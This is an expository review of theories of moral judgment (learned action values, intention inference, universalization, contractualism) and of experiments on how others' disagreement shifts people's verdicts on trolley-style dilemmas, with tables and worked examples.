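Suppose a small boy has no feelings yet about pushing, so its value for him is 0. Each time he pushes another child, an adult scolds him, and the scolding is worth −10 to him. With a learning rate of 0.3, the value changes as follows.

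| Push | Old value | Outcome − old value | Change | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | −10 | −3 | −3 |
| Second | −3 | −7 | −2.1 | −5.1 |
| Third | −5.1 | −4.9 | −1.47 | −6.57 |

If nobody notices the fourth push, the value rises only to about −4.6. Pushing still feels bad to him, even though he wasn't punished this time. This persistence makes the theory an attractive account of Frank's case. An adult who grew up like this can agree that the push would save five lives and still recoil from it, because the feeling comes from past punishment and doesn't depend on what this push would do. Few people have been punished for throwing switches, so on this theory they should feel less aversion to throwing one.

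The boy has learned a number attached to pushing, not a rule in the sense of a general condition that he checks. Nichols's learner, by contrast, uses the same scoldings to infer which rule the adults are enforcing. The boy's kind of learning would also explain why, as Cushman and Greene observe, people tend to regard physical force as morally irrelevant, since they have no reason to endorse an aversion they learned on the playground.

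Some of the best evidence comes from a 2012 experiment in which Cushman and three colleagues asked people to perform pretend violence, such as firing a fake gun at an experimenter. The participants knew it was harmless, but their blood vessels constricted, a sign of stress, more than when they watched someone else do the same thing or made similar movements with no violent meaning. If they had been responding only to the results they expected, the pretend violence should not have caused this extra stress. The study measured bodily stress, though, and a person can find an act unpleasant without judging it wrong.

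The theory is weakest at explaining which acts count as alike. Nobody learned to judge Frank's act by seeing people punished for stopping trains with other people's bodies. Its value has to come from acts like shoving in the playground, and not from acts like pulling a stranger out of the way of a car, which also involve sudden force but which people praise. The update rule does not determine which of these acts count as similar to Frank's. Ned and Oscar make the same movement with the same kind of switch, so a value attached to the movement would be the same for both. A defender can instead attach values to the steps of a plan, since getting the train to hit a man is a step in Ned's plan and not in Oscar's, but then the learner must first represent the plan, as in Greene's theory.

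### Reading an intention off a plan

Max Kleiman-Weiner and three colleagues proposed in 2015 that people infer an agent's intentions by reasoning backwards from what she does. The observer considers the act, the alternatives the agent had and what each would have caused. Assuming that the agent chose whatever best served her aims, the observer works out which aims would make this choice sensible, and then which effects were necessary to her plan.

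An observer can test whether an agent intended an effect by imagining it away and checking whether the agent would still have a reason to act. Denise's plan would work just as well if the train passed the man on the side track without touching him, so she did not intend the collision. Frank did intend it, because his plan would fail if the train missed the man he threw. Thomson's test removed the victim from the story, whereas this one removes a single effect, so an observer can check an agent's effects one at a time. The verdict then depends on what the agent intended and how good or bad the results are, and can come in degrees.

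This approach can replace Mikhail's presumption of innocence with a probability. Suppose an observer thinks that one person in 1,000 in Denise's position would want the man dead. A murderer and a rescuer would both have reason to turn the train, so seeing her do it barely changes the estimate. Suppose instead that there is a second side track with nobody on it, and she still sends the train at the man. If a murderer would do this 99 times in 100 and a rescuer would do it by mistake once in 100, the chance that she wanted him dead rises from 0.1% to about 9%. Learning that she had quarrelled with him would raise it further. Mikhail's model does not specify how much evidence overturns the presumption.

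Cushman and Young found that people see means as more intended than side effects, even in the stories about a rock. This supports the general idea, but it is weaker support for the claim that people reach these judgments by this sort of calculation, because Mikhail's simpler procedure gives the same answers in the usual cases.

The test faces two problems raised earlier. It implies that Frank did not intend the man's death, and that Knobe's chairman did not intend the harm to the environment, though most people called that harm intentional. A supporter can reply that the chairman's indifference reveals bad values, and that people use "intentionally" partly to report those values. But a theory on which people judge intention only by what a plan requires still does not predict their answers. Plan inference is perhaps best seen as a rival to the first half of Mikhail's model, which builds the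 act tree, and as a possible source of the input that the emotional theories lack.

### What if everyone did that?

Contractualist philosophers hold that an act is permissible if it fits arrangements that everyone affected could accept. Psychologists have studied this tradition much less than the conflict between duties and outcomes, but some now think ordinary people use a version of it.

In 2020, Sydney Levine and colleagues described a method they call universalization, in which people ask what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same thing. Suppose Ana wants to save a minute by walking across a lawn. If 500 people a day would like to do that, letting everyone cross would kill the grass, so Ana should go round. If nobody else wants to cross, letting everyone do so would do no noticeable damage, and Ana may cross. Her own footsteps do no noticeable damage in either case, so somebody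 who considered only the effects of her act would let her cross both times, while somebody with a fixed rule against walking on grass would stop her both times. Universalization gives different answers in the two cases because it also depends on how many people would use the permission.

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, looked for such reasoning using 25 scenarios about queues. They recruited 407 people online and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant read about people who wanted to skip a queue at a deli, a bathroom or airport security. At the deli, one customer has dropped his spoon, another wants to buy a second soda, and a third is diabetic and urgently needs sugar. At the airport, one traveller's flight leaves in 20 minutes and another's in three hours.

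For each scenario, participants said yes or no to skipping the queue. They also rated, on a scale from −50 to +50, how skipping would affect the person who skipped and the people waiting, and how much better or worse off people would be if everyone in that situation did it. Half the participants gave their verdicts first and half gave their ratings first, but the order made no significant difference in any scenario.

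Approval of skipping the queue varied gradually across the scenarios. A flat rule against skipping would have produced low approval everywhere, and a subtler rule, that people may skip if they don't want the main thing the queue is for, would have split the scenarios into two clear groups. The rating about everyone doing it was the one most closely related to people's verdicts.

Awad and colleagues treat the gradual pattern as a first hint that people were not using a simple rule, but the hint is weak because each person answered only yes or no. If 60% of participants followed one strict rule and 40% followed another, the averages would also look gradual. The correlation is also open to another explanation, because people who already disapprove of skipping the queue for a soda may say for that reason that things would go badly if everyone did it. Asking the questions in a different order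 does not rule this out, since people can form a verdict before anyone asks for it.

Experiments avoid both problems when they vary how many other people want to do the same thing but keep the act itself the same, as Levine's 2020 study did. *Resource-rational contractualism*, by Levine, Chater and colleagues, reviews such work and reports that many people judge as universalization predicts without being prompted.

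### Rules as cheap agreements

*Resource-rational contractualism*, which appeared online in 2024, makes universalization part of a general theory. Ideally, everyone affected by a decision would meet and negotiate, case by case. This is rarely practical, so people approximate it in a "resource-rational" way, accepting some loss of accuracy to save time and effort. The 2025 paper *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* recommends the same approach for AI systems.

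People can save effort by skipping the meeting and either imagining how it would go or reusing what they agreed last time. They can also avoid settling every case separately by adopting a standard for how much each person's welfare counts or which acts to rule out. For example, someone who wants a colleague's granola bar can imagine asking her for it. Following the rule against taking other people's things takes even less effort, but the person will sometimes go hungry when the colleague would gladly have shared. A rule is worth having if the thinking it saves outweighs the harm from such mistakes.

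The theory takes its idea of a good agreement from the mathematician John Nash, who argued in 1950 that rational bargainers will choose the division that maximises the product of their gains. Levine and colleagues give the example of ten tokens, each worth $1 to one person and $2 to another. Giving all ten to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the first person would get nothing and would never agree. An equal split gives them $5 and $10, which add up to only $15 but have the highest possible product, 50. Most people would probably find the equal split fairer, which is hard to explain if moral rules are shortcuts to the greatest total welfare.

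Levine and colleagues describe an experiment in which a man can earn a large sum by painting his neighbour's house blue while the neighbour can't be reached. Participants' verdicts depended on whether the man would share enough of the money that the neighbour would have agreed. A model based on this imagined bargain predicted the verdicts better than models based on rules or on total welfare. The experiment is the most direct evidence for the theory, because a rule about property would forbid the painting at any price.

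The theory can also explain where exceptions come from. Many people would let a customer who got the wrong coffee go straight to the counter, but not one who is just in a hurry. A queue is meant to share out waiting and coffee fairly, and the customer with the wrong coffee has already waited. Someone who understands this purpose can work out the exception without having heard of it. Mikhail's model also has exceptions, in the form of legal defences, but it has no comparable procedure for producing new ones.

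People should think harder when a case is unusual, because a shortcut is more likely to go wrong, or when much depends on it, because a mistake would do more harm. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Resource-rational moral judgment*, raised the stakes in two dilemmas and found that more people gave up the general rule for a method that took more effort.

The two runaway trains are harder to explain by agreement. If the six people in danger could meet beforehand, without knowing who would be the one and who would be among the five, they should agree to the sacrifice, whether it takes a switch or a push, because it would give each of them a five in six chance of surviving. If they did know their places, the one would refuse in both cases. Either way, agreement gives the same verdict on Denise and Frank. Levine and colleagues can say that people condemn Frank by applying an easy rule against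 pushing, but by their own account people should give up such a rule when a case is rare and the stakes are high, and few cases are rarer than Frank's or have higher stakes.

Levine and colleagues also acknowledge that their theory does not explain why people condemn acts without victims, or why parents feel bound to care for infants, who have nothing to bargain with. It also does not readily explain why many people object when a desperate worker agrees to terrible wages. Lloyd's commentary, *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, adds judgments about animals and future generations to these problems, and argues that theories based on duties or outcomes explain more than Levine and colleagues allow. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026), another commentary, questions whether limits on computing power alone decide which method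 people use. Levine, Chater and colleagues revise and improve parts of the theory in their response, *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*.

The theory may also explain too much. A verdict that matches what people would agree to supports the theory, but supporters can dismiss one that doesn't as an error caused by a low-effort shortcut. To avoid this, researchers have to specify in advance when people will use each shortcut, as Wu and colleagues did for the effect of stakes.

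### How much a mind can take into account

In the workshop paper *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) ask what makes some moral problems harder to compute than others. They work at Marr's computational level and propose two measures. Breadth is how much of the moral world a person represents, and depth is how far the person follows the consequences.

They represent a situation as a network and define breadth as the number of separate units plus the number of links between them. A council that treats a village of 40 households as a single block has a breadth of 1. If it considers each household, and every pair of households affects each other, the breadth is 40 + 780 = 820. Lumping households together saves the council much work, but it must treat them all alike. Depth is the number of steps ahead that a person evaluates. Because time and attention are limited, people usually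 have to trade breadth against depth.

The value of a course of action is the sum of everybody's welfare at each step, with later steps counting for less. Suppose a council can close a clinic, which brings a benefit of 10 now and a loss of 4 in each of the next five years, and each year counts for 90% of the year before. A councillor who looks only at the present sees a gain of 10, while one who looks five years ahead sees a net loss of about 4.7. They disagree about the clinic although they value the same things. Kanwal and colleagues use the term "moral regret" for the expected loss from using such a shortcut, compared with unlimited reasoning. If keeping the clinic open has a value of zero, the first councillor's regret is about 4.7.

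On their view, the traditional ethical theories are strategies that work well under different limits, and moral progress can consist in getting closer to the ideal with the same resources. The point about disagreement is useful because people often assume that someone who reaches a different verdict must have different values. But the proposal is less neutral between ethical theories than it sounds. Its ideal reasoner adds up welfare, which implies that anyone who thinks Frank's push is wrong whatever its results is relying on a shortcut that has failed. The formula could count a push as bad in itself if it recorded how each person came to be harmed, but then it would need an account of which ways of harming matter, which Mikhail's rules are meant to provide. No experiments support the framework yet, and it is better at describing what a theory of moral computation has to explain than at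 explaining judgments about Denise and Frank.

### Where other people's views could enter

These accounts differ on what should happen when someone learns that others disagree. If moral feelings are learned action values, a stranger's disapproval is a mild punishment, so one instance should shift the feeling slightly, and the shift should remain after the stranger has gone. If people judge by imagined agreement, learning that everyone in a queue is happy to let a man through should change the verdict at once, because the verdict is partly about their consent. In Mikhail's model, bystanders' opinions about Denise are not part of the act tree. They could still change a person's verdict by suggesting a fact about the act that the person had missed, or by affecting performance.

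The accounts also differ on how much of the process people are aware of. Greene describes an experiment in which people tended to choose the rightmost of several identical items and then justified the choice by the item's supposed qualities. If moral emotions work the same way, someone swayed by the group might sincerely give another reason for their judgment. Someone who has deliberately imagined a negotiation can more easily tell whose views counted.

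| Account | Does the mind store a rule? | Is the process unconscious? | Where could other people's views enter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral grammar | Yes | Yes, up to the verdict | In learning the rules; later, through new facts about the act or effects on performance |
| Dual-process theory | Not for the emotional response; deliberation may use one | The emotional response is automatic; the weighing is largely conscious | By arousing emotion, or as a reason to think again |
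| Learned action values | No, only a value for each type of act | People feel the value but need not know how they learned it | As praise and punishment, which change the value |
| Plan inference | It needs none to infer intention; the verdict may use one | Probably, for the most part | As evidence about what the agent wanted |
| Agreement-based accounts | Yes, as a shortcut | Following a rule can be automatic; imagining an agreement is probably deliberate | As evidence of what people would accept |
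| Bounded Morality | Only where a rule is an efficient strategy | Left open | As information about whom to consider, or as a cheap substitute for one's own reasoning |

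## What happens to moral judgments when others disagree

Other people's opinions could change a moral judgment, whether it comes from a stored rule, a learned feeling or an imagined agreement. Experiments on moral conformity measure how often this happens.

Suppose Lena hears four people say that it is permissible for Frank to push the man off the bridge, and then says so herself. An experimenter can test whether she conformed by also asking her beforehand, but people who answer the same question twice sometimes change their minds for no particular reason. The experimenter can instead ask a comparable group of people who hear nobody else's answers. But if they also answer without an audience, they differ from Lena in two ways.

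The change must also concern the moral question. If the four strangers only convince Lena that the man is heavy enough to stop the train, she has changed her mind about a fact. An experimenter can check for this by asking her about the facts as well as her moral verdict.

### Speaking after the group

In 2013 the psychologists Kundu and Cummins repeated Asch's conformity experiment with moral dilemmas in place of lines. According to *Moral conformity in a digital world* (Bocian, Gonidis and Everett, 2024), participants judged the dilemmas either alone or among confederates, who swayed their verdicts on both permissible and impermissible acts. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* (Capuano and Chekroun, 2024) lists the effect as strong, but the study had only 33 participants. If half of them judged alone, chance could make the two groups differ by up to about 35 percentage points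 on a divisive dilemma. Averaging over several dilemmas reduces this error, but so small a sample still gives only a vague idea of the size of the effect.

Lisciandra, Colombo and Nilsenova (2012), in *Conformorality. A Study on Group Conditioning of Normative Judgment*, compared violations of moral norms with violations of social norms and norms of decency. Their main study, published in 2013, had 97 student participants. People conformed less on moral norms than on the other two kinds, but they did conform, especially when social presence was high.

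The best-documented experiment of this type, *Online Moral Conformity* (Paruzel-Czachura, Wojciechowska and Bostyn, 2023), took place on Zoom. It randomly assigned 120 adults in Poland to answer 12 dilemmas aloud, either alone or after four confederates. On eight dilemmas, all four confederates gave the answer that most people had rejected in earlier research. The other four dilemmas were fillers, on which the confederates mostly disagreed with one another, so that participants would not guess the experiment's purpose. Interviews afterwards showed that no participant had guessed it.

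The table shows how many people said yes to each of the eight dilemmas. The last column is the shift divided by the share of people who, when alone, gave the answer the group opposed. It estimates what share of the people who would have disagreed with the group went along with it.

| Is it acceptable to … | Group's answer | Yes, alone | Yes, after the group | Share who went along |
|---|---|---|---|---|
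| stop a colleague from taking a coma patient's organs | No | 70% | 60% | 14% |
| stop a colleague from torturing a suspected art thief | No | 77% | 63% | 18% |
| shoot a dying sailor so that the crew has enough air | No | 68% | 57% | 16% |
| break the arm of a terrorist's son to prevent a bombing | No | 78% | 62% | 21% |
| stop a waiter from serving a tyrant food that would kill him | Yes | 60% | 68% | 20% |
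| cut short a woman's dialysis, which would kill her, to spare two others nausea | Yes | 5% | 23% | 19% |
| let a daughter be sexually exploited to feed the family | Yes | 0% | 17% | 17% |
| take a healthy man's organs to save five patients | Yes | 0% | 15% | 15% |

Paruzel-Czachura and her colleagues found a statistically significant shift on four of the eight dilemmas: the terrorist's son and the last three. The result for the terrorist's son is weak, because its p-value was 0.037 on a one-sided test and they ran eight such tests. By the measure in the last column, the group had much the same effect on every dilemma, winning over about one in six of those who would have disagreed. The differences in significance don't show that people conform on some dilemmas and not on others, because answers vary little by chance when almost everyone agrees, so a rise from 0% to 15% stands out more clearly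 than a fall from 70% to 60%.

In Asch's experiments, people went along with the group about a third of the time. Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues expected more conformity, because moral dilemmas are harder and more subjective than comparing lines, but they found only about half as much. Even this may be partly an effect of having an audience, since the people who answered alone spoke only to the experimenter. Answers to the filler items did not differ between the alone and group conditions, but this is a poor check because nearly everybody gives the same answers to them.

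### Numbers on a screen

Lisciandra and colleagues' participants did not conform when they read the others' answers on a computer screen and typed their own. The sample was too small to show that moral conformity requires hearing or seeing other people. To reliably detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations, researchers need about 100 people in each group, which is more than the whole study had.

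Larger studies do find an effect. In 2017 Kelly and four colleagues recruited 592 people in the United States for one such study. Fedorov (2024), in *An Experimental Analysis of Moral Conformity*, counts it among the first on moral conformity online. Each participant read a story about either a family that eats its dead pet dog or passengers on a sinking lifeboat who sacrifice an injured man. Some learned that 58 earlier participants (65 for the lifeboat) had found the act morally condemnable, others learned that the same number had found it acceptable, and the rest learned nothing about other people's judgments.

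On a scale from 0 (completely acceptable) to 10 (completely condemnable), participants who had read about condemnation rated eating the dog at 7.1, and those who had read about acceptance rated it at 5.8. For the lifeboat, the ratings were 6.1 and 4.8. Each gap is about 0.4 standard deviations. Ratings from people who learned nothing about others' views fell in between and did not differ significantly from either group's. The effect is modest, but participants had little information about what others thought. Hearing that 58 people condemned an act did not tell them how many approved of it, so they never strictly learned what the majority thought.

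Kelly and colleagues also used real numbers, quoting counts from an earlier survey without mentioning the people who had answered the other way. This avoided a problem with most of these experiments, in which researchers invent a majority, usually one that holds the opposite of what most people think. Participants may find it hard to believe that four ordinary strangers would all cut short a woman's dialysis to spare others some nausea. Real groups seldom agree on such things, so experiments with invented majorities measure how people respond to a situation that rarely arises.

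A second experiment, with about 1,000 people, paired the count with a typical argument from someone who agreed with it. Some arguments appealed to a principle, such as that nobody has the right to decide who gets thrown overboard, while others only expressed outrage or sympathy. Ratings moved in the direction of the count by 1.1 points (dog) and 0.9 points (lifeboat) with a rational argument, but by only 0.3 and 0.1 points with an emotional one. In the first experiment, the count alone had moved ratings by an average of about 0.6 points in both stories. The comparison is rough because the participants were different, but adding an emotional argument may have made the count less persuasive than it was alone.

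The advantage of rational arguments fits poorly with Haidt's view that moral judgments usually begin as intuitions, though he allows that people sometimes persuade each other with reasons. It is less clearly evidence of conformity, because someone who changes her mind after reading a good argument might have done so even if only one person had made it. To separate persuasion from conformity, the researchers would have needed another group that saw the arguments without the numbers.

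### Judging the same person twice

Bocian and colleagues asked about people's character, so they did not measure moral judgment in the narrow sense of a verdict on an act. In their first study, 103 Polish students read 20 short descriptions at home and said whether the person in each was mainly good or mainly bad. One description was of a woman who gets a job only because her father is close friends with the boss. About two weeks later, the students answered again in a laboratory, after three confederates who always contradicted the student's first answer. The students changed 43% of their answers.

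That is a much higher rate than on Zoom, but the study had no control group that answered twice without pressure. Bocian and colleagues note that moral judgments are fairly stable, with correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7 when people repeat them after a week. If opinion on a question is evenly divided, a correlation of 0.65 means that about 18% of answers change spontaneously. The figure could be higher here, because the researchers chose behaviour that people find neither harmless nor outrageous. If it was 18%, the group would account for roughly 25 of the 43 percentage points.

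The significance tests do not establish whether students conformed to the group, because they compare only how many called someone good before and after hearing it. The confederates contradicted every student, pushing some from good to bad and others from bad to good, and changes in opposite directions cancel out in this comparison. For example, more than half the students changed their answer about a cheerleader who boos her own school's team, but the test found no significant difference.

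In the second study, 138 British students wore virtual-reality headsets and answered after three avatars. Those who believed that other people controlled the avatars changed 30% of their answers, while those who believed that the avatars ran on artificial intelligence changed 26%. Both effects may be small after allowing for spontaneous changes. The difference was not significant, but this is weak evidence that people yield to machines as readily as to humans, because the pandemic stopped the study before it reached its planned 200 participants. Wolff's four-study dissertation provides better evidence. In it, advice on sacrificial dilemmas influenced people about equally whether it came from an AI system or a human.

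### Which majorities do people follow?

In *An Asymmetric Moral Conformity Effect*, Bostyn and Roets (2017) gave people trolley-type dilemmas together with invented figures on how earlier participants had answered. They reported that people conformed strongly when they read that most others had refused the sacrifice (a deontological majority), but hardly at all when they read that most had accepted it (a consequentialist majority).

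Bostyn and Roets attribute this to the bad reputation people get for accepting such sacrifices. If that makes people less willing to appear consequentialist than deontological, they should readily join a majority that refuses the sacrifice and hesitate to join one that accepts it.

If this is right, the asymmetry should be especially large when other people are listening. In the Zoom study, which Bostyn co-authored, participants answered aloud to four strangers with their cameras on. That paper classes the first four dilemmas in the table as deontological pressure and the last four as utilitarian pressure. Some of the labels are odd. All four confederates said it was unacceptable to stop a colleague from torturing a suspect, and it is hard to think of a duty that this answer expresses. In dilemmas where the labels do fit, a deontological group won over 16% (the dying sailor) and 21% (the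 terrorist's son) of those who would have disagreed, and a consequentialist group won over 17% (the exploited daughter) and 15% (the healthy man). So there is little sign of an asymmetry in the setting where reputation should have mattered most. A defender could reply that strangers who all accept a sacrifice are unlikely to think badly of someone who agrees with them. But participants who read about a consequentialist majority on a screen had the same reassurance and were also anonymous.

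Fedorov tested the claim in Russia, using percentages on an online form as Bostyn and Roets had done. In his first two experiments, which had the same design, 72 and 130 people judged 18 dilemmas. On 12 of them, one group read that 75% to 85% of people had accepted the proposed act, and another read that the same share had rejected it. The other six were fillers that showed opinion split almost evenly. A control group saw no figures. In the combined data, the consequentialist majority increased the number of consequentialist answers by 1.08 out of 12. The deontological majority reduced it by 0.31, a change that could easily be due to chance.

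Fedorov describes this as the reverse of what Bostyn and Roets found, but the evidence for an asymmetry is weaker than it looks. Both estimates have a standard error of about 0.4, so the difference between the two majorities' effects (0.77 answers) could well be due to chance too. The deontological majority also had fewer answers to change. Participants typically gave only about four consequentialist answers, which left roughly eight answers that the consequentialist majority could change and four that the deontological majority could. The consequentialist majority shifted about 14% of the answers it could have changed, and the deontological majority shifted about 8%.

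Fedorov suspected that his dilemmas were lopsided, so in a third experiment he made the invented majority always oppose the more common answer. In this experiment, 143 people judged 27 dilemmas. The experimental group saw consequentialist majorities on nine, deontological majorities on nine and nearly even splits on nine. Both kinds of majority swayed participants' answers about equally. The odds are about two to one that a randomly chosen participant who saw the majorities gave more answers in their direction than a randomly chosen participant from the other group.

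Women responded to consequentialist majorities about half as strongly as men in this experiment. Fedorov thinks this could explain the original asymmetry, since 75 of the 91 people in Bostyn and Roets's first study were women. But it cannot explain why the asymmetry appeared again in their second study, in which 190 of the 392 participants were women. The sex difference is also doubtful, because it was barely significant, appeared only in dilemmas told in the third person, and was absent from his first two experiments.

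Fedorov's other suggestion is more plausible. Bostyn and Roets used no fillers, and everyone who saw a consequentialist majority saw one on all ten dilemmas. By the sixth or seventh, participants may have stopped believing that most people had voted to kill somebody.

Hennig and Rebholz (2022), in *Applying the Advice Taking Paradigm to Moral Cognition Research*, planned a replication in Britain with the original ten dilemmas. The results deserve some caution because they appear only in the abstract of a conference talk that was later withdrawn, *Applying an Advice Taking Approach to Moral Cognition Research*. Among 242 people who answered each dilemma once, the asymmetry appeared as before. Another 483 people gave a first answer, then saw the figures and answered again. In that group, both majorities influenced answers, and the overall effect was symmetrical.

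| Experiment | Participants | Majorities each person saw | Whom people followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostyn and Roets, two studies | 91 and 392 | All in one direction | Mainly deontological majorities |
| Hennig and Rebholz, one answer | 242 | All in one direction | Deontological majorities only |
| Hennig and Rebholz, two answers | 483 | All in one direction | Both |
| Fedorov, first two experiments | 72 and 130 | All in one direction | Consequentialist majorities only |
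| Fedorov, third experiment | 143 | Both directions | Both |
| Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues | 120 | Both directions | Both |

People can evidently conform in either direction. Results have been one-sided only in experiments where each participant saw majorities that all leaned the same way, and the favoured side differed between those studies. In a second plan with nearly the same title, Hennig, Rebholz and Hütter (2023) proposed to show each of 389 people some majorities leaning each way, which would directly test whether consistency among the majorities explains the one-sided results.

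Two other findings bear on the reputational explanation, one against it and one for it. Keshmirian and colleagues (2022) found that people's judgments became more utilitarian when they could discuss a dilemma in a group, the opposite of what one would expect if they were worried about looking callous. Wolff found that deontological advice reliably changed people's choices, while utilitarian advice hardly did. But that advice came with an explanation, so the deontological advisers may just have had better arguments. People in some populations may be slightly more willing to side with others who hold deontological views, but the evidence does not show that consequentialist majorities generally fail to influence people, and it gives little reason to think that reputation is the cause.

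### Who holds out

Most people keep their moral judgments most of the time when others disagree. In a later study with a different design, Fedorov (2025) classified 34% of participants as showing pronounced conformity in at least one direction. Personality questionnaires did not predict which participants these would be.

Some studies report far higher figures because they count differently. Capuano and Chekroun list a 2020 experiment by Goodmon and colleagues in which 179 students at an art school chose punishments for sexual harassment after hearing a majority choose one that was much too harsh or too lenient. About 83% of them conformed at least once. But someone who gives in one time in six, more or less at random, has a 77% chance of giving in at least once in eight attempts. The share of people who conform at least once therefore depends more on the number of attempts than on how easily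 people yield.

How a person feels about a particular issue may matter more than her general personality. Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka (2012) had 170 students discuss torture in an online chat where they faced an opposing majority. The researchers also measured moral conviction, the sense that one's position on an issue is a matter of fundamental right and wrong. According to Capuano and Chekroun, students with stronger moral conviction resisted the majority more in both their public and private statements.

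This finding suggests that sacrificial dilemmas exaggerate how easily people change their moral judgments to match a group's. Few people have a settled view about what to do in a submarine with too little oxygen, and nothing in their lives depends on it. However, Aramovich and colleagues measured students' conviction but did not manipulate it. A student who felt strongly about torture may also have known more about it, or had friends who agreed with her, in which case their influence would have helped her resist the group in the study.

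Some results also suggest that strong feelings do not always keep people from conforming. Nobody who answered alone on Zoom thought it acceptable for a parent to let a daughter be sexually exploited to feed the family, but after four strangers had approved, one person in six approved too. It is hard to believe that the participants had no convictions about this. In a 2022 experiment by Bolderdijk and Cornelissen, even vegetarians and vegans tended not to sign a petition for vegan options once the majority had refused. They had presumably not changed their minds about meat. Conviction may help people keep their beliefs more than it helps them state those beliefs in front of others.

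The kind of norm matters too, though the studies disagree about how. Besides Lisciandra and colleagues' result for adults, Capuano and Chekroun report a 2016 study by Kim and colleagues in which 132 four-year-olds conformed more on social conventions than on moral questions. They conformed on moral questions about as much as on simple visual ones. This would fit a moral grammar, or any other account in which even small children treat hitting as different in kind from wearing pyjamas to school. But Bocian's Polish students changed only 36% of their answers about breaches of social norms, such as talking loudly on the phone in a cinema, compared with 52% for unfairness and 46% to 48% for disloyalty, disrespect for authority and impurity. The only other rate that low was 32%, for acts that harmed someone.

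Those percentages include spontaneous changes, so people may have firmer opinions about cruelty and phone calls than about cheerleaders. Lisciandra and colleagues found that judgments about moral norms were also more stable over time. To show that people resist pressure more on one kind of norm than on another, an experimenter would have to compare cases on which people are equally likely to change their minds without pressure.

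None of the moral experiments described here systematically gave participants an ally. An ally greatly reduced conformity in Asch's experiments, and according to Simply Psychology, so does a dissenter who gives a different wrong answer. This suggests that people conform less when the majority is not unanimous, even if no one agrees with them. Yes-or-no dilemmas cannot test this idea, because anyone who disagrees with the majority must agree with the participant. A rating scale could, if the dissenter's rating were even further from the participant's than the majority's was.

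The online studies give a hint about what such an experiment might find. People who read that 80% accept a sacrifice also learn that one person in five refuses it, so anyone who would refuse has many allies, though unseen ones. Yet percentages like these changed people's answers in all three of Fedorov's first experiments. Either allies reduce conformity less in moral judgments than in judgments about lines, or they have to be in the room to help much.

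### After the group has gone

Experimenters have seldom checked whether the changes last. Aramovich and colleagues found that the majority still influenced the opinions students gave after the chat, though students conformed less in private than in public. *Compromising on Moral Issues*, a 2025 conference paper, reports two preregistered studies in which people judged ten dilemmas individually, then as a group, then individually again. The groups' verdicts moved towards the view most members already held, and the individual judgments changed afterwards. The majorities were real, which makes the result more convincing than one based on invented figures. But the members may have heard each other's arguments, so some of the change could be ordinary persuasion.

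It is easier to show that a changed judgment persists after a conversation than to show that it lasts for weeks. Bocian and colleagues came close to a good test of whether it lasts, because they had private answers from two weeks before the group session. Asking for private answers again two weeks after the session could have shown how many of the changes remained.

Reviewers have called for more replications and meta-analyses of conformity in general. The most recent meta-analysis that Capuano and Chekroun cite combines 125 Asch-type experiments and finds a large average effect of 0.89 standard deviations. It would be wrong to apply that figure to moral judgment, because in Asch-type experiments the group is usually mistaken about something anyone can see. There are far fewer moral experiments, and they define conformity so differently that averaging their results would not mean much yet.

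A follow-up could also include cases that the group never discussed. Suppose that a month later Lena still says Frank may push the man. If she has only adopted a verdict about Frank, she should still condemn a surgeon who kills a healthy patient for his organs. If the group has changed the principle she judges by, she should also judge the surgeon more leniently than before.

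## Does the group's view add to one's own judgment or replace it?

If Lena has become more lenient towards the surgeon as well as towards Frank, the group has probably changed a principle she judges by. But it could have changed her answer about Frank without changing her principles. Other people's views could change what she says, her verdict, how she understands the act, or the rule she applies to it.

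### Four ways to change Lena's answer

Judging alone, Lena would condemn both Frank's push and Ned's diversion of a train onto a loop where a man's body will slow it. A group could change her answers in any of these ways.

- What she reports: Four people have just said that Frank may push the man. Lena still thinks he may not, but she says "permissible" because she doesn't want to be the only one who disagrees.
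- Her verdict: Lena understands the case as before and still thinks it is generally wrong to use one person to save others. But she doubts that four sensible people would all be mistaken, so she concludes that the push is probably permissible, though she cannot see why.
- Her description of the act: After four people approve of Ned, Lena comes to see him as steering the train away from the five, with the man on the loop merely in its way. She still condemns using people, but she no longer thinks that Ned uses anyone.
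- Her rule: Lena comes to believe that it is permissible to use one person to save five.

An experimenter could tell these apart by questioning Lena alone some weeks later, provided the influence had lasted that long.

| What the group changed | Private verdict on the same case | Description of the act | Verdicts on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she reports | As before | As before | As before |
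| Her verdict | Changed | As before | Mostly as before |
| Her description | Changed | Changed | Changed only if she reads them in the new way |
| Her rule | Changed | As before | Changed wherever the rule applies |

Mikhail's "in order to" test would help show whether Lena's description of the act has changed. If she used to say that Ned turned the train in order to hit the man, and now denies it, her act tree has changed. To detect a new rule, the experimenter needs cases that share the structure of the old ones without looking like them. The surgeon case is a good choice because another case about a man on a bridge might only remind her of what she said about Frank.

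Asch's interviews suggest that the first three kinds of influence occur even when people compare lines. Some students came to trust the group, and others only went along with it. Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues recount that a few others seemed not to notice that their answers were wrong. Asch called this a distortion of perception, and it roughly matches a change to the description. Because people often explain their judgments badly, the interviews are weak evidence of how common each kind of influence was.

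A group's view can affect Lena's verdict by adding to her own judgment or by replacing it. In the first case, she weighs the group's view together with the result of her own computation. In the second, she drops her own result and adopts the group's view.

### A worked example

In a made-up example, Lena's own computation gives her a 20% chance of answering "permissible", and three peers all say "permissible".

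If Lena treats each peer as independent evidence that is right 60% of the time, a peer is 1.5 times as likely to say "permissible" when the act is permissible as when it is not (60% against 40%). Three such answers multiply the odds by 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4. Lena's odds that the act is permissible rise from 20:80 to about 67.5:80, which is a chance of about 46%.

Now suppose she replaces her own answer with the group's 30% of the time and otherwise ignores the group. Her chance of saying "permissible" is 30% plus 20% of the remaining 70%, or 44%. Telling 46% from 44% would take thousands of participants.

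The results are very different if Lena starts out almost certain that the act is wrong, with only a 2% chance of answering "permissible".

| Lena's own chance of saying "permissible" | If the peers' views are added as evidence | If the group's answer replaces hers 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 46% | 44% |
| 2% | 6% | 31% |

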